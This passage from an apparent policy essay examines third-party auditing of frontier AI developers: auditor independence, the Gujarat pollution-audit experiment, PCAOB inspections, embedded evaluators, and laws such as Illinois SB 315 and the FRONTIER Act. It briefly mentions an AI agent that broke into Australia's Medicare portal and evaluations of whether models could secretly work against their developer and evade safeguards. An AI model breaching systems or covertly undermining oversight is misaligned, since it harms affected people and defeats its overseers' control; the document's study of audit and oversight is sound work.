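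Third-party assessors can confirm a developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing methods or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion that a model is safe. They can test the developer's claims with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can also supply expertise that the developer lacks, for example by designing a test for a specialised biological risk. An assessor who supplies expertise is helping the developer with its own testing, so that work doesn't give the public an independent check on the testing.

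The two accounts overlap a good deal on how to test a model, but they differ over who decides what the outsider examines. In the Frontier Model Forum report, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the work should go, and they provide the minimum information necessary. The report mentions model weights as something to protect from assessors. Under the other proposal, an auditor would investigate whether the company was protecting the weights properly.

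The narrower approach is practical because few people understand both AI and either biological weapons or hacking, and it uses them on models that are close to a dangerous threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that tests are often difficult to repeat exactly, and that a review of documents shows how a company meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they behave under attack.

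But an assessor who sees only the model a developer chooses to show her can make most of the abstraction errors described above, however good her tests are. She could confirm that the flagship model refuses to help with a cyberattack and never learn that an internal version lacks that safeguard. An investor or customer should therefore give a favourable assessment of this kind much less weight than an AAL-2 audit, even if both used the same tests.

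## Who pays auditors, and who checks them

An auditor with all the access she needs can still go easy on a company. In most industries the company chooses her, pays her and decides whether to hire her again, so she may lose the client if her report is harsh. Even an honest auditor may give the benefit of the doubt to a client she wants to keep.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

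Auditors of frontier AI have few potential clients, which makes the pressure worse. An auditor with 15 equal clients loses about 7 per cent of her income if one leaves, while an auditor with three loses a third.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for the factories most likely to pollute. The factories hired and paid the auditors. The court added sensible safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

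The system still worked badly, and the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues so. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

With the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits. A random draw put 233 plants under new arrangements and left the other 240 to hire auditors as usual. The new arrangements had four parts:

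1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

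Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the usual system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution levels in both groups.

| | Usual system | New arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit, beyond the share that the re-checks found | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
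| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings of airborne particles in the same narrow range | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors were clearly making numbers up. They reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, while re-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. A reading just under the limit was convenient because it was less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

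The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at the plants where they worked under the new arrangements, so the result can't be due to better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangements (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The fall came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Part of the estimated fall also depended on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

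An honest report was riskiest for the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually collude.

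Gujarat kept much of the package. The state's pollution board adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the board's guidelines also require a second check of auditors' work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors receive a fee fixed in advance.

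### Applying the results to AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy, because it works with any number of companies. In the experiment, the money came from funds raised for the study. A permanent scheme for AI would need a levy on developers or taxpayer money, and the companies would have to lose control over both the choice of auditor and the payment.

Random assignment is harder for AI because there are so few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, and measuring smoke at one textile plant is much like measuring it at another. An AI auditor may need months to learn how one company's systems work, and an expert in biological weapons may be unable to check computer security. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. For AI, a public body could pick at random from a short list of qualified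 teams and assign each for, say, three years.

If five developers each had one audit a year, re-checking 20 per cent of the audits would mean re-checking one. With so few audits, a regulator could re-check part of each instead.

The re-checks would also have to cover parts of the audit that have a right answer. Two people who measure the same chimney should get about the same number, and so should two auditors who count the employees with access to a model's weights. But two auditors could disagree in good faith about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. If their pay depended on agreeing with the re-checker, they would have a reason to guess what she was likely to think. Accuracy pay therefore suits verifying specific claims much better than making broad judgements about safety.

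Duflo and colleagues expect a small market to have one advantage, which is that reputation will matter more because everyone will hear about a bad auditor. However, they point out that in recent American history, even very concentrated markets haven't kept reporting honest without oversight.

I think the most important condition is that the regulator is willing to act on what auditors find. Factories cut their pollution when an honest report could lead the regulator to shut off their electricity. An honest audit of an AI developer will change much less if nobody can delay a release or impose a penalty large enough to matter to the company.

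### Inspecting financial auditors

American companies choose and pay their own financial auditors. Congress kept that arrangement in 2002 but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors. The board registers and investigates audit firms and can fine them. It inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and must publish a report on each inspection.

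Most of the board's $362.1 million budget for 2026 comes from a levy on public companies and securities brokers, according to the SEC (2026), the federal securities regulator that oversees the board. The board therefore doesn't depend on fees that audit firms can withhold. The levy is similar to the central fund in Gujarat, except that it pays for the inspectors and not for the audits.

The main result of an inspection is the share of audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support her opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms.

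| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four accounting firms audit about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value. The share of their inspected audits with problems fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Other auditors do worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reported problems in 39 per cent of all the audits that the board inspected in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) put the figure for audits of brokerage firms at 66 per cent in 2025.

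A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient, for example because the auditor checked too few sales. The deficiency rates also don't describe all audits. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, examine only parts of each one and change their focus from year to year. The board therefore warns against the common practice of comparing results over time or between firms.

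Inspectors picked only 12 of Deloitte's 64 audits at random in 2025, and found none of those 12 deficient. This is weak reassurance, because if one in ten of all Deloitte's audits had serious gaps, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 28 per cent of the time.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the latest figures suggest. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent in 2025, about twice the published one. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private. The four final reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer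 suspects the board or the SEC removed some findings, but admits this is speculation. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the drafts and the challenges secret. They would have the same problem with an inspector of AI auditors unless the law creating it required it to publish what it removed from a draft and why.

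The board is also changing what it inspects. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the chair wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system for controlling quality. This resembles the move from prescriptive to management-based rules and carries a similar risk, since a firm can have an excellent quality manual and still do poor audits. The change will also make future deficiency rates harder to compare with those in the table.

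Even so, the inspections gave the public an independent check on auditors' work, which frontier AI lacks. BDO's own opinions would not have revealed that most of its inspected audits in 2023 and 2024 were deficient.

### Accreditation, pooled fees and insurance

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. They hope a body outside government could change its methods as quickly as private companies do.

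The AI evaluation field would also set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so an organisation could qualify to audit computer security without knowing about biology. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers.

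These rules would make the conflict of interest visible and limit some of the damage, but the developer would still be the client. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Two candidates are a pooled fund and insurance.

A pool would collect money from every frontier developer and use it to pay auditors the developers hadn't chosen. It needn't be expensive. If five developers each paid $3 million a year, well above the estimated minimum for an AAL-2 audit, the pool would have $15 million a year, about 4 per cent of the PCAOB's budget. The difficulty is deciding who controls the pool. If the developers sat on its board, they could choose lenient auditors together instead of separately. A government could also underfund it, as critics fear is happening to the PCAOB.

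Insurers have a different reason to want accurate audits. If they cover the damage when a model helps criminals break into a bank, they lose money when an auditor overlooks a weakness. They can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit coverage for those risks.

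Insurance should work best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for, such as data leaks. A biological attack could cost more than any insurer holds. Bankruptcy limits an insurer's losses, just as it limits a developer's, so the insurer would have too little reason to pay for precautions against the worst cases.

### Letting private regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private firms a larger role than auditing. Under their proposal, called regulatory markets, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company has to buy regulation from one of these regulators. The government supervises the regulators and takes away a regulator's licence if its clients fall short of those outcomes.

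Hadfield presents markets in which private regulators compete as a way to bring private investment and invention into regulation. Suppose the required outcome is that no released model gives a novice more than a small amount of extra help with a dangerous pathogen. One private regulator might require trials with human volunteers, while a competitor might monitor customers' requests and cut off suspicious accounts. If the competitor achieved the same result for half the price, developers would switch to it, and neither method would need a legislature's approval.

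The obvious objection is that developers would choose the least demanding regulator. A strict firm would lose clients until it relaxed its standards or closed, and other firms would learn not to be strict. Something like this happened in Gujarat, where audit firms could win business by being known as lenient.

Supporters can reply that Gujarat's auditors sold reports, whereas a licensed regulator would answer for results. If a lenient regulator's clients caused harm or failed government tests, it would lose its licence and all of its income. Competition would then favour the cheapest method that works, and not the cheapest signature. Some developers might also pay more for a strict regulator whose approval impressed customers. (Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat.)

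This reply works only if the government can measure results, as the colleges did with smoke and waste water. Officials could count data leaks or scams and compare regulators, but for catastrophes they would have only indirect tests, such as novice trials. A careless regulator could go ten years without a disaster and look as successful as a careful one.

The threat to withdraw a licence also has to be believable. Gujarat's rules allowed the state to decertify dishonest auditors, but dishonesty was still normal. If only three firms could regulate frontier developers, withdrawing one firm's licence would leave its clients without a regulator and give the other two more power, so officials would hesitate. I would try regulatory markets first on common, measurable harms.

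### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators and give them roughly the access that employees have. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

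Both companies have since made appointments. Anthropic's first was Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

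Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have had Anthropic computers and office space since October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter thezvi, gives Apollo's terms.

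| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Limited to a narrow investigation | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers, for four months |
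| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Needs Anthropic's approval | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI chose good partners, in thezvi's view, but did not give them the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Under Apollo's terms, it can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a safety test, but the records were missing and OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo couldn't publish what she had said. It could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

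Staff also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, some of their former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

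Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. Bank inspectors work for an authority with legal powers, and the bank can't remove them. METR can publish an embarrassing report, but Anthropic invited it in, and no law requires Anthropic to invite it again.

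Critics also worry that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will become less impartial. They may come to like the people they assess, adopt the company's view of which risks are realistic, or hope for a job there. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited a plant for about three days a year, so we can't infer from the experiment how evaluators would behave after months of working alongside staff.

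I don't think this is a good reason to keep evaluators out, because from outside the company they can't examine internal systems such as the agent behind the Medicare breach. A better answer is to separate gathering evidence from judging it. Evaluators inside the company could collect records and run tests, and colleagues who had never worked there could write the conclusions. Teams could also rotate, although each rotation would lose some of the knowledge that made the access useful.

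### Too few auditors

All of these proposals need people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that make them. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. The two embedded teams whose size is public have six people each. METR is on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists. It has investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and begun looking into Anthropic's incidents. If METR became too busy or lost its reputation, both developers would lose one of their main outside critics.

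Estimates of the wider workforce are rough. Tom's Guide repeats a documentary's figures of more than 20,000 people working on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focused on safety. Most safety research has nothing to do with auditing, so the second figure isn't a count of auditors. It also depends heavily on who qualifies as working on safety.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the auditing field needs a viable business model. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would fund the audits themselves. Developers would then pay no fee, but the amount of auditing would depend on donors, who would be subsidizing companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Evaluators can also depend on a developer for resources other than money. For example, OpenAI is supplying the computing power for Apollo's tests, which a small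 non-profit would struggle to buy.

Large consultancies could quickly supply many more people than the non-profits. But they are the firms most likely to sell other services to AI developers or build products with them. American law restricts which other services a financial auditor can sell to a company it audits. A similar rule for AI would force a firm like Accenture to choose between auditing a developer and doing other business with it, and the other business will often be worth more.

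## What the audit laws require

Starting in January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, even if few qualified auditors exist by then. How much anyone learns from those audits depends on what the law requires the auditor to check.

An auditor could check *compliance*, *adequacy*, or both, and a developer can do well on one and badly on the other. Compliance means that the developer obeyed the law and kept the promises in its own safety framework. Adequacy means that the framework is good enough to keep the danger acceptably low.

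Suppose two developers use the same 300-question test on pathogens. Developer A promises extra safeguards for any model that answers more than 250 questions correctly. Developer B promises them for any model that answers more than 60 correctly, and also commits to a trial with human novices before every release.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| New model's score | 240 | 90 |
| What the developer did | Released the model without extra safeguards | Added the safeguards, but skipped the trial because the release was late |
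| Compliance audit | Pass: the score was below the threshold | Fail: staff broke a promise |
| Adequacy audit | Fail, if a model that scores 240 could help an attacker | Possible pass, if the safeguards work well |

Someone who saw only the compliance results would think A was the safer company. An adequacy audit would correct that impression, but the auditor would have to decide how much danger is acceptable and defend that threshold, rather than take the one on A's website as a compliance auditor can.

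### Illinois checks compliance

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Advocates had also sought audit provisions in the California and New York laws, but the final versions did not include them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

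The audit requirement applies to companies that California's SB 53 defines as large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one section of the law, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act. On the narrower reading, an auditor could give a clean report to a developer that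 had missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. The auditor would still have to check whether the developer had done what its framework promised about incidents, because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks.

The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may have only a few months of conduct to examine. The text sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

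The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Latham & Watkins expects this to shrink the pool of candidates considerably, since financial auditors may not know enough about AI and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit. No one accredits the auditors. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no criteria for frontier AI are widely accepted yet, so the first auditors will largely have to choose their own.

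Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. These rules remove the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays her and can replace her the next year, and no one re-checks her work. The text doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a consultancy that sells a developer other services. Illinois adopted none of the four changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

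**Access.** The developer must give the auditor all materials that are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It can make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. Because the law mentions materials but not staff or systems, a developer could argue that she has no right to interview engineers or test a model. An audit with those limits would fall short even of AAL-1, the lowest assurance level. She could reply that nobody can confirm from documents alone that a company followed its framework. If they disagree, her only recourse under the law is to describe in her report what she reviewed.

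In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose conflicts of interest and explain the audit's methods. The lead auditor signs the report.

The developer must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General also get the redacted copy, and they are entitled only to a redacted version even if they ask for access to the report. This is a strange choice, because the law already exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so officials could have read the full report without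 exposing trade secrets.

**Penalties.** A developer that doesn't get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An AAL-1 audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, so skipping it makes little sense, but the penalty gives developers no reason to buy a more thorough audit. Failing the audit carries no separate penalty, but breaking the framework is itself a violation. The auditor's report could give the Attorney General evidence that California's Attorney General lacks, unless the developer has redacted the relevant page.

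SB 315 is therefore close to the compliance end of the line. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from transparency to verification, which is fair as long as readers don't take verification to mean that the models are safe. Developer A in the example would pass the audit. The auditor's recommendations must be about how to improve compliance, so she has no clear mandate to write that a threshold of 250 is reckless.

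The assessment of internal controls goes a little further, because it must cover whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for the framework and enough power to carry it out. An auditor could report that the head of safety has no authority to delay a release, even if the framework never promised that authority. The auditor judges whether these management arrangements are good enough, but not whether the thresholds or safeguards are.

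### California makes assessment voluntary

Under California's SB 813, the state designates independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, and developers can choose whether to use one. From 2029, a second California law, AB 1405, will require anyone who calls themselves an AI auditor to register with the state and follow rules on independence. Illinois law determines which developers must hire an auditor.

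Developer A has little reason to volunteer. A careful developer might do so to impress customers, but then the assessments will mostly cover companies that expected good results. Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered a stronger incentive by giving developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by a model that one of these bodies had certified.

Supporters saw this as a fair exchange. A developer would accept outside scrutiny before an accident and get more legal certainty afterwards, and the protection was valuable enough that the state wouldn't need to force anyone to take part. Critics objected that a private body paid by the industry would decide whether an injured person could recover damages. A developer would also have had good reason to choose the body that issued certificates most readily.

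The objection is strong when the certificate provides little assurance. If an assessor examined a model for three weeks and missed a serious flaw, the victims would bear the harm from her mistake. Protection would be easier to justify after a deep audit by someone the developer hadn't chosen. Even then, a court could treat the certificate as evidence of care without letting it block liability.

The law may still affect liability without such a clause. In a negligence case, a developer could point to a favourable assessment to show that it took reasonable care. A victim could ask why the developer had declined an assessment that the state had made available. Courts would have to decide how much weight to give each argument.

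Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 moved up the schedule for some of the state's work on independent verification. An order like this can make state agencies act sooner, but a general requirement that developers submit to an audit would need another statute.

### The FRONTIER Act would check both

The most ambitious proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, the bill assigns the assessment of compliance and the assessment of adequacy to different outsiders (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

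The federal version would require large frontier developers to have a yearly compliance audit, in language close to that of Illinois. It gives the auditor a right of access to personnel and systems as well as materials, which would settle the argument over interviews. It also defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This would cover a young company that spends heavily and sells little, which the Illinois threshold misses. Neither threshold would cover a company that trained a frontier model only for its own use and had no revenue.

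Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. Under this bill, the Department of Commerce would license these organisations. They would judge whether a developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months. Their work would cover models the developer used only internally, such as the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

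#### How much risk is acceptable

The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. In a simple version, let *B* be the expected benefits, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause. The model passes if

*B* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / *L*.

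Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2.5 per cent. An assessor who puts the chance at 1 per cent would calculate an expected loss of $20 billion and approve the model, while one who puts it at 4 per cent would calculate $80 billion and reject it. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to show which assessor is right, so a developer could look for an honest assessor who is optimistic about the risk.

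The definition also lets a developer stop reducing risk too early. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent, the expected loss is $40 billion and the model passes. A $10 million safeguard that halved the chance would save $20 billion in expected losses, but the definition, read literally, wouldn't require it, although a duty of reasonable care almost certainly would. The definition also treats a gain for customers as making up for a danger to people who never agreed to bear it.

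Even so, this test would cover Developer A's choice of threshold, which a compliance audit can't assess. Developer A would have to persuade somebody outside the company that 250 was sensible.

#### Licences and deadlines

An organisation seeking a licence would have to submit a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it would use, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, would first have to determine that the plan was adequate and that the organisation was independent of the AI industry.

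The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the organisation's methods obsolete. The organisation would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had ignored it. An assessor would therefore risk its licence by being too lenient, which partly answers the worry that firms in a regulatory market will compete to be lax. However, this depends on officials noticing bad assessments before a disaster reveals them.

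The developer would still choose and pay the organisation. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and for a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether the market has enough independent firms. It doesn't create a pooled fund or assign organisations to developers at random.

The reporting steps are quick:

1. The organisation sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
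2. Within 14 days the developer tells the organisation what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another 7 days the organisation gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to both at once leaves less room to negotiate over the findings than in Illinois, where the developer receives the report first. Federal officials could also read the unredacted version on request. If the organisation later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because the model had gained a new ability, it would have to report this within seven days rather than wait for the next scheduled report.

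The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. The organisation would have to refer any imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Neither California's nor Illinois's frontier AI law gives an official this power. Until the rules on corrective action exist, however, a developer could be free to tolerate a wide range of reported risks that fall short of an emergency justifying a shutdown.

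#### Protection for the assessor

The FRONTIER Act would shield assessors from liability, whereas the dispute in California was about shielding developers. If a catastrophe occurred, nobody could sue a licensed organisation that had assessed the model, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

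There is a reasonable case for this shield, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any firm in the field, and few non-profits would take the work if they might have to pay for a harm the developer caused. But it also protects careless assessors, because a merely negligent firm would risk its licence and reputation but not its money. Under the bill, an organisation that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance has also not committed wilful misconduct. This rewards assessors for following the procedure even when they suspect it has missed something.

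#### Where the bill stands

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as in committee since 23 July. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

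The original bill would stop Illinois from enforcing its audit duty, because it bars state rules on third-party audits of catastrophic risk. The rewritten bill would also override state laws, but only less stringent ones. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the audits and incident reports required by the federal law are at least equivalent.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January must be reintroduced. A Democratic Congress would then need the signature of a president who opposes state regulation of AI developers and has signed only voluntary measures of his own. Even if the bill became law in March 2027, the rules for licences would be due that September, and the duty to hire an assessor would begin no later than a year after the first licence. If the first licence came six months after the rules, that duty could begin as late as early 2029.

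### Europe's evaluators and the White House accord

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its riskiest models, in addition to running its own tests. It doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and properly but couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic because there are so few evaluators, but a company that offers poor access or little time may get no suitable applicants.

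These evaluators test what a model can do, and their findings go to the AI Office with the company's own report. They don't have to certify that the company kept its promises. The code requires the developer itself to check periodically whether its framework is adequate and whether staff are following it, the two questions that the FRONTIER Act separates. The Commission then has to judge whether the developer's assessment was too lenient. In Europe, public officials therefore decide whether a framework is adequate, and they can use outside tests as evidence.

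The White House accord of September 2026 is the loosest of these arrangements, and no court can enforce it. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to internal controls, a board committee, and an outside "auditor or evaluator". A company could meet that last commitment with either a full audit of the company or a few weeks of testing on one model.

| | Who has to take part | What the outsider checks |
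|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2028 | Compliance, plus internal controls |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | AI systems whose developers volunteer |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Large developers | Compliance with the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment every six months (bill) | Very large developers | Adequacy |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | What the model can do; officials judge adequacy |
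| White House accord | Nobody is legally bound | Left largely open |

### Who supports which kind of audit

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that independent assessment now has supporters on most sides of the debate, though they don't all want the same thing. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act. A developer might support the bill because one federal rule would be easier to follow than many state ones, the original version would have blocked stricter state rules, and a favourable report from a licensed body would reassure customers. OpenAI's position on the rewritten bill will be more informative, because that version no longer blocks stricter state rules.

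The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had earlier described a smaller role for outside assessors, in which developers decide when to bring them in and how thorough their assessments are. Compulsory assessments every six months would take that decision away from developers.

Fathom, an advocacy group for independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supports it because it leaves start-ups alone and covers only a handful of companies. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen argued in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that safeguards should be in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to Levi and colleagues.

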